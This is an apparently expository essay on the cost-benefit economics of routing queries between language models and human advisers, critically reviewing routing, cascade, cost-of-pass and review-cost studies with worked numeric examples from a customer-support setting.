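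When Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10, the gaps in BART score correlated only weakly with the gaps in GPT-4's ratings (0.26 to 0.46, depending on the models). Routing got worse as the correlation fell. They sensibly recommend measuring this correlation on a small sample before training on a score that takes little compute.

When the small model was much weaker than the large one, its estimated probability of matching the large model was zero for nearly 90% of training queries. They therefore counted the small model as good enough if it came within a margin t of the large one, and chose t to spread the training labels as widely as possible. That choice helps training, but it doesn't reflect the difference in quality that the firm would pay for.

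A margin equal to the deferral threshold would be more useful. In the table above, advisers beat the model by more than 0.20 in 55% of comparisons on the account question and never on the delivery question, so this margin ranks the two questions correctly. It still doesn't measure how far a win exceeds the margin.

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes covered 64 models, which left very few for any one pair, so the paper grouped the models into tiers and learned the probability that a model from the top two tiers beats one from the third. The router calls the strong model when this probability reaches a threshold. Some versions also used about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

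On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by a judge model, Ong and colleagues' best router closed half the gap between Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4 by sending 13.4% of queries to GPT-4. Random routing needed to send 49% to do the same. The reported saving of 3.66 times is the ratio of these shares, so it compares the router with random routing, not with always using GPT-4.

They describe the result as 95% of GPT-4's quality because the scores were 8.8 and 9.3. But if 8.8 is halfway between Mixtral's score and GPT-4's, Mixtral alone scores about 8.3, which is already 89% of GPT-4's quality by the same calculation. Elbakoury and colleagues rightly object to these percentages when the scale has no stable zero. Even for accuracy, such percentages can obscure a large increase in errors. A system that keeps 95% of a 99% accuracy is 94.05% accurate and makes nearly six times as many errors.

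Elbakoury and colleagues are less convincing when they treat RouteLLM's threshold as a cut-off on quality gained per dollar. That treatment is correct only if win probability and gain rank the queries in the same order, and they don't in the delivery and account example. RouteLLM's training votes record only which model won or that there was a tie, not the size of the win.

Routers trained only on Arena votes did no better than chance, or barely better, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ong and colleagues attribute this to the mix of questions, since Arena users rarely ask anything like these. The GSM8K results support this explanation. Adding GPT-4's preferences, made without an answer key, cut the share of GPT-4 calls needed to close half the gap from 54% to 34%. But GPT-4 may be better than Arena users at spotting wrong answers,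 so this doesn't settle how well users' votes track correctness.

*BEST-Route* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), by most of the Hybrid LLM team, samples up to five answers from a small model and keeps the best one. Its router predicts the probability that this answer scores at least as high as GPT-4o's under armoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. It then picks the cheapest combination of model and number of answers that reaches a chosen probability, or GPT-4o if none does. A smaller reward model, trained on pairs of answers to the same query, chooses among the small model's answers. This use of rewards is sound because it relies only on their order within one query.

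BEST-Route cut costs by 60% while the average ArmoRM score fell by 0.8%. Whether 0.8% is a small drop depends on where the scale puts zero. ArmoRM scores run from −1 to 1, and Ding and colleagues print two answers to a question about having a fever. The answer that says when to see a doctor scores 0.127, and the one that leaves this out scores 0.112. The second score is 12% lower, but it would be only 1.3% lower if the scale were shifted to run from 0 to 2. If GPT-4o's average were also 0.127, a 0.8% drop would match the effect of leaving out the advice on when to see a doctor for one patient in 15.

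At the same savings, BLEU and ROUGE, which count words shared with a reference, fell by 18% and 22%, far more than the 0.8% drop in armoRM score. Neither metric agrees well with human judgment, so these figures don't show that a fifth of the value was lost. But the armoRM score may overstate quality, because BEST-Route selects answers with a reward model that imitates armoRM. BEST-Route beat its main rival on all three measures, so the comparison between routers is more trustworthy than the 0.8% figure.

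Lai, Hu and Ye (2026) collected human votes on live queries in *RouteJudge*. A user sets a budget, and 19 routers each recommend one of the models that fit it. The platform shows anonymous answers from the two most recommended models. The user picks a winner, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and each router gets the result for the model it recommended. By June 8, 2026, users had cast 109 votes. One version of RouteLLM had the highest rating and won 67% of its decisive votes, while another version won 27% and Hybrid LLM won 18%. There are far too few votes to rank the routers, since Hybrid LLM's 18% could be 2 wins out of 11. Lai and colleagues call the results a snapshot.

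The win rate excludes ties and cases where both answers are bad, and collecting more votes wouldn't fix this. These are often queries where paying for a better model gains little. Query C in the five-query example would probably get "both bad", since even the adviser scores only 0.40. Users also vote without seeing cost or waiting time. That is right for measuring quality, since the utility formula subtracts these separately, but it means that a high win rate alone doesn't justify an expensive choice.

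The selection of answers also affects the results, because a router is neither rewarded nor penalized when its model isn't one of the two shown. If a query needs a specialist model and only one router picks it, users will probably never see that model's answer.

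## Put a price on mistakes and bring costs to one unit

The deferral rule compares a gain in quality with a cost in dollars, so it needs a price for quality. In the five-query example, a full-quality answer is worth $40. A firm could estimate this value from what happens after a worthless answer. Suppose that, compared with a perfect answer, a worthless one brings 75% of customers back for a second contact at $8 each, costs $4 in compensation on average, and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing a customer who would have brought in $300 of profit. The total is $6 + $4 + $30 = $40. Most of it comes from lost customers, probably the part the firm knows least about.

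Computing costs are easier to convert, because providers charge by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Response time needs a price per minute, which depends on who is waiting. At $0.50 a minute, a model that takes four minutes longer costs the support centre $2, the same as a 0.05 loss in quality.

### Prices as points of indifference

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put these costs into one reward per query:

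r = −(C + λₜ · T + λₑ · 1{error} + λₐ · 1{no answer}),

where C is the computing cost in dollars, T is the response time, and the three λs are the prices of time, of an error and of giving no answer. Each price marks a point of indifference. The price of error is the most that the deploying organisation would pay to avoid one unsatisfactory answer. A hospital that uses a model to take medical notes might put it above $100 and pay only $1 to save a minute. For a shop's search engine, a mistake might cost $1, but a delay of a tenth of a second already drives customers away.

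When quality is pass-or-fail, this reward equals the utility formula minus a constant, and the price of error is V. If a wrong answer is harmful as well as useless, the price is V plus the harm. The price of giving no answer is again Chow's fixed refusal cost. In a deferral system, the builder should replace that fixed cost with the adviser's cost plus λₑ times the adviser's chance of being wrong.

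Firms rarely know these prices exactly, so Zellinger and Thomson recommend finding the best system for a range of them. In the five-query example, deferring a query pays once V exceeds $8 divided by the gain:

| Query | Gain | Deferring pays when V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.40 | $20.00 |
| B | 0.30 | $26.67 |
| C | 0.10 | $80.00 |
| D | 0.10 | $80.00 |
| A | 0.05 | $160.00 |

Any V between $26.67 and $80 leads to the same decisions. The lost customer in the calculation above could therefore be worth anything from $167 to $700 without changing which queries the centre defers.

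Raising V from zero also traces the best quality available at each level of spending. Zellinger and Thomson prove that this works in general under some regularity conditions. The method can miss a good trade-off if the curve of achievable results has a dent, but they consider this a minor problem because randomly mixing two systems gives any result on the straight line between them.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

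Zellinger and Thomson work out a price of error for medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits:

λₑ = average payout × P(lawsuit | error)
= average payout × P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error).

They round the average payout to $500,000 and take two thirds of lawsuits to involve a genuine error. A doctor has a 7.4% chance of a malpractice claim each year, or about one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is one claim per 100,000 diagnoses. They also assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, so

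λₑ = $500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333.

They introduce the estimate as about $1,000 and later use a range of $100 to $1,000, but their inputs give $333.

The error rate, the shakiest input, is extrapolated from a finding that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. The price per error would fall to $67 if one diagnosis in 20 were wrong and rise to $3,333 if one in 1,000 were. It falls as errors become more frequent because the number of lawsuits stays the same. The calculation also applies the average payout to every claim, although many claims end without a payment, and it leaves out legal fees and lost patients.

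A bigger problem is that the estimate measures the doctor's liability rather than harm to patients. Its inputs imply one lawsuit for every 1,500 errors, so the other 1,499 add nothing to it. If one error in 100 did $500,000 worth of harm, the average harm would be $5,000 per error, 15 times the estimate. A hospital that used $333 would defer fewer diagnoses to doctors than would be best for its patients, even if that figure accurately reflected its legal risk.

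### When a better model is worth its price

Two models tie when the extra cost of the better one equals the value of the errors it avoids:

critical price of error = (extra computing cost + λₜ × extra time) / reduction in error rate.

If a model costs 2 cents more per query and makes errors 20 percentage points less often, the firm should choose it once an error costs more than 10 cents. If it also takes a minute longer and a minute costs $10, this threshold rises to about $50.

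Zellinger and Thomson tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B), which write out long chains of working before answering, against three ordinary ones (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B). All six answered 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and took up to 10 times as long. Zellinger and Thomson then compared average rewards at prices of error from $0.0001 to $10,000.

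They give two different sets of critical prices, above which reasoning models do better:

| Price of time | In the introduction | In the detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| $10 a minute | $10 | $100 |

They don't explain the differences. The $0.20 comes from curves that average the rewards of all the models in each group. Comparing the best model from each group could well give a different figure, but nothing confirms that the $0.01 was calculated that way. For a support centre where an error costs $40, the difference in the first row doesn't matter, because both figures are far below $40. In the second row, $40 falls between the two figures, but $10 a minute is $600 an hour, far more than most customers' time is worth. At up to $5 a minute, reasoning models generally did better once an error cost more than $10.

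Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful human work should usually use the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than computing. This still looks right for short answers. *Mind the Delay* (2026) gives prices and judge-model scores for three sizes of Qwen3 on instructions, summaries, questions and stories. The average score is 78.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 89.5% for the 32-billion one. The larger model costs about $0.0003 more for a query with 500 tokens in and 500 out, so it pays if a full-quality answer is worth more than a quarter of a cent, ignoring response time.

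But the conclusion relied on costs of 1 to 10 cents per query, and today's models often work on much longer tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on its Intelligence Index, at $3.26 and $7.63 per task. A firm choosing by score alone could easily pay more than twice as much for nothing. Late November figures on Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page show a harder choice:

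| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 minutes |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 minutes |

If each index point meant one more task completed in 100, Wonder would justify its price only when a completed task was worth more than $85, or $171 counting time at $0.50 a minute. The index combines nine different tests, so this conversion is only approximate. At $40 a task, the cheaper model would probably still be the better buy, but the firm would need its own error rates to be sure.

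### When one large model beats a cascade

Cascades are also harder to justify when errors are expensive, because the money saved on computing has to make up for any mistakes that the first model lets through. Zellinger and Thomson compared Qwen3 alone with three cascades that tried one of the ordinary models first. The first model estimated the probability that its own answer was right and passed the question to Qwen3 if the estimate fell below a threshold, which they set on 250 questions and tested on the other 250. Qwen3 alone generally did better once an error cost more than $0.10 if time was free, $10 if time cost $0.50 a minute, and $1,000 if time cost $10 a minute.

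These cascades could save little money because Qwen3 cost less per token than any of the three first models, although it generated more tokens. The results at the highest prices of error also depend on very few answers. With 250 test questions and a price of error of $10,000, one extra mistake lowers the average reward by $40, far more than any computing cost.

The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B did much better than the others, beating Qwen3 alone in most settings, even at a price of error of $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to how well Llama judges its own answers. However, Llama 3.1 405B also graded every answer in the experiment. They think this had little effect because the grading prompt included the reference answer, but the prompt printed in their appendix contains only the problem and the proposed solution. If they used that prompt, Llama's self-check and its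 grading were nearly the same task, so its self-checks would look accurate even where both verdicts were wrong. Using a different grader, or simply comparing the outputs with the numeric answers, would settle the matter.

The theory behind their explanation doesn't depend on the grader. Let p be the share of queries that the cascade defers, and let D, E₁ and E₂ equal 1 when the system defers, when the first model is wrong and when the second model is wrong. The cascade's error rate is

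(1 − p) · e₁ + p · e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates over all queries. The first two terms give the error rate from deferring the same share at random. The covariances measure how far each model's errors gather among the deferred queries. Take a first model that is wrong on 30% of queries, a second that is wrong on 10%, and a deferral rate of 30%. Random deferral gives an error rate of 24%. If the first model would be wrong on 70% of the deferred queries and the second on 20%, the covariances are 0.12 and 0.03, and the cascade's error rate is 15%.

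Zellinger and Thomson rate a cascade by the first model's covariance alone, because the second model's covariance is usually much smaller. This shortcut fails when both models tend to get the same queries wrong, for the same reason that ranking by model quality failed on query C. In this example, if all of the second model's mistakes fell on deferred queries, the error rate would be 19%, but the first model's covariance would not change.

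Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, restates the result using AUROC, the chance that a confidence score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Averaged over all deferral rates, the accuracy gained over random deferral is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½),

where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies and both AUROCs use the first model's confidence score. With accuracies of 70% and 90% and an AUROC of 0.8 for the first model, the gain is 6.3 percentage points if the score reveals nothing about the second model. If it predicts the second model's mistakes equally well, the gain drops to 3.6 points.

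Bouchard's experiments seem to favour cascades more. On five benchmarks with eight models to choose from, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Some of this gain probably came from spending money that the single model left unused, which a random mix of two models would also do. But the main difference from Zellinger and Thomson's result is that Bouchard fixes the budget. With a fixed budget, a firm may be unable to run the best model on every query, so a cascade helps. But if each error costs the firm $40, five points of accuracy are worth $2 per query, so it should usually raise the budget.

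### The cost of one correct answer

A firm can compare models without a price of error if it asks what one correct answer costs. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this for a model m and a problem p as

cost-of-pass = (average cost of one attempt) / (probability that an attempt is correct).

A model that charges 10 cents an attempt and is right one time in four needs four attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is 40 cents. If it never solves the problem, the cost is infinite, so Erol and colleagues use the price of a human expert instead. They set that price at $20 for problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The average cost was then $15.33 for Llama 3.1 8B and $2.03 for o3-mini, although one attempt by o3-mini cost about 2 cents. Nearly all of the $2.03 was the price of experts for the few problems that o3-mini never solved. The calculation uses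 measured success rates to select the cheaper option, model or expert, for each problem. A real deferral rule would have to rely on estimates, so it would cost more.

Zellinger and Thomson object that repeated attempts at one query aren't independent draws at the model's average accuracy. A model that is right on half of all queries may get some right every time and others never. The objection is correct when average cost is divided by average accuracy. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and the model solves one query 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Dividing the averages gives $2 per query, but retrying until the model succeeds costs $5.56 per query on average.

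Erol and colleagues' definition largely avoids this difficulty, because they ran each model eight times on each problem and calculated the cost problem by problem. Attempts at the same problem are independent as long as the model starts afresh each time. But eight runs are too few for hard problems. A model with a 5% chance of success fails all eight runs 66% of the time, and its estimated cost-of-pass is then infinite instead of the cost of 20 attempts.

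*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) uses four recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, on each of 500 software tasks. One attempt completed 59.7% of the tasks, and up to four attempts completed 70.0%, while the average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions cost more than that average, at $3.02 each on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth, because mostly hard tasks were left. A firm should allow another attempt only if a completed task is worth more than what each extra completion costs. If a completed task is worth $5, the firm should allow two attempts, and if it is worth $40, all four.

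These figures depend on a test that shows whether each attempt worked. For free text, the system would have to ask a judge model, which costs money and passes some bad answers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out the expected cost when attempts are independent and the system keeps the last one if all fail. With one check per attempt and at most M attempts, it is

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴹ) / s,

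where s is the chance that an attempt passes the check, rightly or wrongly. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are acceptable and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Then s is 0.62 and the system needs about 1.6 attempts on average if there is no limit. But 13% of the answers that pass are unacceptable. With a price of error of $40, they cost $5.16 per query, and cost-of-pass leaves this out.

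Erol and colleagues show that ignoring the cost of wrong answers can be badly misleading. They told Llama 3.1 8B to pick answers at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real system with an expert as fallback. A $1 penalty per wrong answer would add about 75 cents per question to the cost of guessing. Erol and colleagues suggest adding such penalties and excluding useless baselines. In a support centre the penalty is essential, because customers receive the wrong answers too.

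### Queries and errors with different stakes

So far every answer has had the same value, but values usually differ in practice. The builder can allow for this by replacing V in the deferral rule with V(x), the value of a full-quality answer to query x. Suppose query C comes from a business customer, so that a full-quality answer is worth $120 instead of $40. C's gain is still only 0.10, but it is now worth $12, which is more than the $8 for an adviser. The centre should therefore defer B, C and E, for a net utility of $160 instead of the $156 from deferring only B and E. The system needs C's value before it decides whether to defer, so the query or the customer's record must contain some sign of it.

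Errors on the same query can also differ in severity. A firm can give each level of severity its own price and add up the expected costs:

| | Minor errors ($10 each) | Severe errors ($10,000 each) | Expected cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 0.20% | $21.00 |
| Adviser | 12% | 0.05% | $6.20 |

The adviser makes more errors overall than the model, but deferring costs $8 and reduces the expected cost of errors by $14.80. A rule based on the total error rate would keep these queries with the model.

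*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a real verification system, a cascade that uses Jev, the cheap classifier, to check claims against source documents and sends doubtful ones to a frontier language model. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and was only 0.83 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. It approved 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 23.2% for Jev alone, but one of two statistical tests left this improvement in doubt. With accuracy almost unchanged, the extra money makes sense only if approving an unsupported claim does much more harm than rejecting a supported one.

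Severe errors are hard to price because few tests find any. At the model's rate of 0.20%, a check set of 200 answers contains no severe error 67% of the time. Even if 1,000 answers contain none, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, which at $10,000 per error is $30 per query. The $8 decision then depends on a rate the test couldn't measure. The builder can collect queries where severe errors are likely, such as those about drug doses or account closures, and weight the results by how common these queries are.

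### Limits on risk

A low average error rate can hide a group of people whom the system always fails. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right on 99% of queries but wrong on every question about a certain medication interaction. If the large model is always right, using the cheap one for every query meets a target of 99% of the large model's quality. Pricing the errors would expose the problem. At $10,000 each, they cost an average of $100 per query across all traffic, compared with 8 cents for sending only those questions to a person.

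The firm may not know the right price or that the group exists. Elbakoury and colleagues therefore suggest setting a minimum quality for each group of queries, such as those in one language or on one topic. The builder then has to measure each group separately, though a larger group's average can still hide poor quality for a small group within it.

They also consider charging a penalty γ for each unit of quality below the minimum, and show that it may have no effect if γ is too small. In their example, the minimum quality is 0.950. A cheap model costs $0.0006 and has a quality of 0.949, while a large one costs $0.015 and has a quality of 0.950. The large model is the better choice only if γ exceeds $14.40 per unit. When the minimum is mandatory, they recommend a fixed rule instead.

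Like a fixed deferral rate, a limit on the error rate implies a price. If meeting a limit on severe errors means deferring 500 more queries at $8 each to prevent one error, the firm is paying $4,000 to prevent it. A manager who would have paid $10,000 should tighten the limit. Measurement is again the difficulty. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) predicted the error rates of 118 answering policies from 100 graded answers, and was typically off by about one percentage point. That is accurate enough to enforce a 10% limit on ordinary mistakes but not a 0.2% limit on severe ones.

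Averages also don't show whether errors happen together. An adviser who misremembers the refund policy misleads a few dozen customers before a colleague notices, while a model that gets the policy wrong may mislead everyone who asks that day. Two systems with the same expected cost can therefore have very different risks of disaster, and a firm that couldn't survive one should limit the worst case as well as the average. Erol and colleagues leave variance and worst cases to future work.

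Some harms can't be priced, usually because the people harmed aren't the ones setting the price. A firm may be willing to pay very little to prevent a privacy breach that nobody can trace to it. Governments put a value on small changes in the risk of death when they set safety standards, so even serious harms can be included in the formula if someone accountable chooses the number. But a patient may reasonably refuse to let a hospital trade a risk to her life against an adviser's wages, and no estimate of V would resolve that objection. In such cases, the hospital can require a person to handle the query, whatever the estimated gain, and publish what the requirement costs.

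## Put a price on human time and waiting

The $8 for a human answer in the five-query example also needs an explanation. Suppose an adviser costs the firm $30 an hour and needs eight minutes for an answer, and the customer's waiting time is worth the same $0.50 a minute. Each minute then costs $1, so an answer costs $8 if an adviser is free immediately. But this assumes that the adviser ignores the model's draft and writes the answer from scratch. In a cascade the draft already exists, so the adviser could edit it, or just read it and decide whether to send it.

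### Fresh answers, edits and approvals

Editing the model's draft is quicker than writing a new answer but may leave some of the model's mistakes. If a review takes three minutes, costs $3, and closes a share s of the gap g(x) between the model's quality and the adviser's, it is worth s · V · g(x) − $3, compared with V · g(x) − $8 for a new answer.

| Query | Fresh answer | Review closing 80% of the gap | Review closing 50% of the gap |
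|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$6.00 | −$1.40 | −$2.00 |
| B | +$4.00 | +$6.60 | +$3.00 |
| C | −$4.00 | +$0.20 | −$1.00 |
| D | −$4.00 | +$0.20 | −$1.00 |
| E | +$8.00 | +$9.80 | +$5.00 |

If review closes 80% of the gap, it beats a fresh answer on B and E and is barely worth its cost on C and D. Net utility rises from $132 to $136.80. If review closes only 50%, a fresh answer is better on B and E, and C and D should stay with the model.

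More generally, review is the best choice for gains between two limits:

review cost / (s · V) < g(x) < (fresh cost − review cost) / ((1 − s) · V).

The firm should send the draft unchanged for queries below the first limit, and an adviser should start again for queries above the second. With s = 0.8, the limits are 0.09 and 0.63, and every query except A falls between them. With s = 0.5, the limits are 0.15 and 0.25, and none of the five queries falls between them.

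To measure s, the builder can give two groups of advisers the same queries, show the drafts to only one group, and have someone grade both sets of answers blind. The share probably varies a lot between queries, because an adviser will notice a garbled reply at once but may miss a wrong refund date. The share can exceed 1 if the draft contains something useful that the adviser would have left out.

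An adviser who may only approve or reject a draft needs even less time, but then the result depends on how many bad drafts get through. Treat B's scores as chances of an acceptable answer, 0.60 for the model and 0.90 for the adviser. Let reading a draft cost $1, and let every rejected draft lead to a fresh answer for another $8. If the adviser rejects a share d of bad drafts and a share f of good ones, then

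share rejected = q₁ · f + (1 − q₁) · d,

quality = q₁ · (1 − f) + share rejected · q₂.

With d = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the adviser rejects 34% of drafts and quality rises to 0.846. After costs, the adviser's review is worth $6.12 per query, compared with $4 for always writing a fresh answer. With d = 0.2 and f = 0, the review is worth only $1.24, and an adviser who approves everything costs $1 per query without improving quality. These figures are slightly generous because they assume the adviser does as well on rejected queries as on the others, which are probably easier.

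### Letting the person decide when to trust the model

One of the first attempts to train a model for team utility concerned a person who can approve an answer without checking it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a classifier that recommends a label and gives its confidence. The person either accepts the label at no cost or solves the case alone at a cost λ. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. If the model is right with probability p and the person with probability a, the person should accept when

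p − (1 − p) · β ≥ a − (1 − a) · β − λ, or equivalently p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

This is the gain rule again, because a right decision is worth 1 + β more than a wrong one. If the person is perfectly accurate, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, the person accepts any label with a confidence of at least 0.75.

As with deferred queries, the model's mistakes below that confidence don't count. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise expected team utility, even at the expense of accuracy. Their formula for one case is

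(1 + β) · h − β if the person accepts,

(1 + β) · a − β − λ if the person solves the case,

where h is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The second line is constant, so training can't make progress on cases that the person solves. To get around this, they started from the most accurate model instead of a random one.

They tested the method on two artificial and four real datasets, using linear models and small neural networks. With the settings above, the linear models changed as follows on the real datasets.

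| Dataset | Cases | Accuracy (points) | Expected utility | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 9,861 | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 1,000 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Hospital deaths | 21,139 | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 6,172 | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |

Expected utility rose on three of the four datasets, but the payoff the team would actually have received fell on all four. It also fell on all four with neural networks. The clearest success was on an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, where the linear model's payoff rose by 0.061. On the FICO data, the retrained model had low confidence on every case, so the person would solve them all for a payoff of 0.50, compared with 0.575 for the original model.

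Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a known mismatch between training losses and the measures people care about. Their formula is probably part of the cause. Suppose the model is 80% confident on a group of cases and right on 80% of them. Accepting its labels gives an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 per case, more than the 0.50 from having the person solve them. But the formula uses the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which is 0.8 for most of these cases and 0.2 for the others, or 0.68 on average. This gives an expected utility of 0.36, so training pushes the cases towards the person even though accepting the labels has higher utility.

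Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for the linear model with the best actual payoff, using two features from each dataset. On the real data the changes were tiny, ranging from −0.016 to +0.007. The most accurate model does not necessarily make the best team, but these results give a builder little reason to retrain it, especially since no people took part. The experiments simulated the person with a formula that treated the model's stated confidence as fully reliable, and the researchers call such complete trust dangerous in real settings.

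### What checking costs

Accepting an answer is rarely free, because somebody has to read it first. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates this cost using OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which contains professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. On 220 of the tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. At median wages, the work cost $361 and the assessment $86, or 24% as much. At the same ratio, the support centre's $3 review would cost $1.90.

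Experts estimated how long the work took and others checked their estimates, whereas software recorded the grading times. The graders were comparing at least two pieces of work, so checking a single draft may well take less than 109 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues then costed a procedure in which an expert checks one draft and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough:

expected cost = model cost + checking cost + (1 − w) · cost of doing the task,

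where w is the share of drafts that graders preferred to the expert's own work. For GPT-5, w was 39% and a draft cost less than a dollar, so the procedure costs about $307 per task, 15% less than an expert working alone. They also costed repeated tries, in which the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. The savings below are multiples, so that 2× would mean half the cost of an expert.

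| Model | Drafts preferred | Model alone | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

Human time accounts for nearly all of the difference between the third column and the last two. OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), saying that models were roughly 100 times cheaper than experts but that this figure left out human oversight. With one try, checking the model's output saves money only if w exceeds 86/361, or 24%. GPT-4o fell below that threshold, so using it would have cost more than not using it.

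The figures for repeated tries rely on the assumption that every new draft has the same chance of success, averaged over all tasks. As with cost-of-pass, this average hides the tasks that a model never gets right, where an expert could keep checking drafts for days. Patwardhan and colleagues point out an error in the other direction, since a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and check the next draft faster.

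The figures for one try are probably too pessimistic, because the calculation treats "fixing" a draft as redoing the whole task and counts even a tie with the expert's work as a failure. Other experts later reviewed GPT-5 drafts that had lost. They rated 29% bad or catastrophic, and in another 23% of ratings they preferred the model's version. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the expert's work. If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, they would redo at most 18% of all tasks, and the average cost would fall to about $150. But the firm would also send out weaker work, so it has to subtract the lost quality, priced at V, from this saving.

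Neither calculation includes the cost of mistakes that the checker misses. About 3% of the losing drafts were catastrophic, or up to 1.8% of all drafts. If the checker missed half of those and each one cost $10,000, the loss could be as high as $92 per task, more than the $54 saved by using GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, and a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* puts the best model at roughly 74%. If ties count as good enough and checking still costs $86, a system at 74% costs about $180 per task plus the model's fee. Checking is nearly half of that. With a stronger model it would be more than half, and the firm would save more by speeding up checks than by buying better drafts.

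### When reviewers can't keep up

People may also check less carefully when there is more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose management set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the number of code changes that engineers submitted for colleagues to review had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

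| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Nearly all the extra work therefore ended in silent approvals or went to the AI reviewers. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, so reviewers may have been skipping the ones that were safe to skip. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But reversals only reveal mistakes that someone notices fairly soon, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

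AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same engineer. This is elapsed time rather than effort, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the comparison didn't account for. Still, a builder who prices the review of a model's work by timing reviews of human work may set the price too low.

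In the five-query example, a rule based on review closing 80% of the gap sends B, C, D and E to review, for an expected $136.80. If overloaded advisers close only 50%, the centre gets $126, which is $6 less than it would get from fresh answers to B and E. The builder should therefore measure s at the workload the rule will create. Slipping a few drafts with known errors into the review queue each week would show whether advisers are still catching them.

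### What waiting adds

So far, an adviser has always been available immediately. Suppose instead that each deferred customer first waits 12 minutes in a queue, at the same $0.50 a minute that the centre charges for a slow model's delay. The wait adds $6, so a fresh answer costs $14 and the deferral threshold rises from 0.20 to 14/40 = 0.35. B's gain of 0.30 is now below the threshold, so only E is worth deferring. Deferring E alone gives a net utility of $122, while deferring both B and E gives $120, the same as deferring nothing. A review with the same wait costs $9. If it closes 80% of the gap, it is still worth its cost on both queries and raises net utility to $124.40.

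The cost of deferring a query should include both its own wait and the delay it causes to the queries behind it. In a textbook queue, one adviser answers queries that arrive at random, and answer times vary randomly around an average of eight minutes. If the adviser is busy half the time, one more deferred query waits an average of eight minutes, costing $4, and adds an average of 16 minutes to other customers' waits, costing $8. If the adviser is busy 80% of the time, the query waits 32 minutes and adds 160 minutes to other customers' waits, costing $80 for the added delay alone, and no query in the example would be worth deferring. Several advisers sharing one queue have much shorter waits at the same workload, but the delay to others still grows quickly as they near full capacity.

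This makes quick reviews more attractive, because an adviser who spends three minutes on a query instead of eight holds up the queue for less time. If review closes only half the gap, a fresh answer to B is better than a review by $1 when nobody is waiting. The two are equally good when each minute of the adviser's time costs other customers 20 cents in delay. For E, they are equally good at 60 cents.

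### A price that rises with the queue

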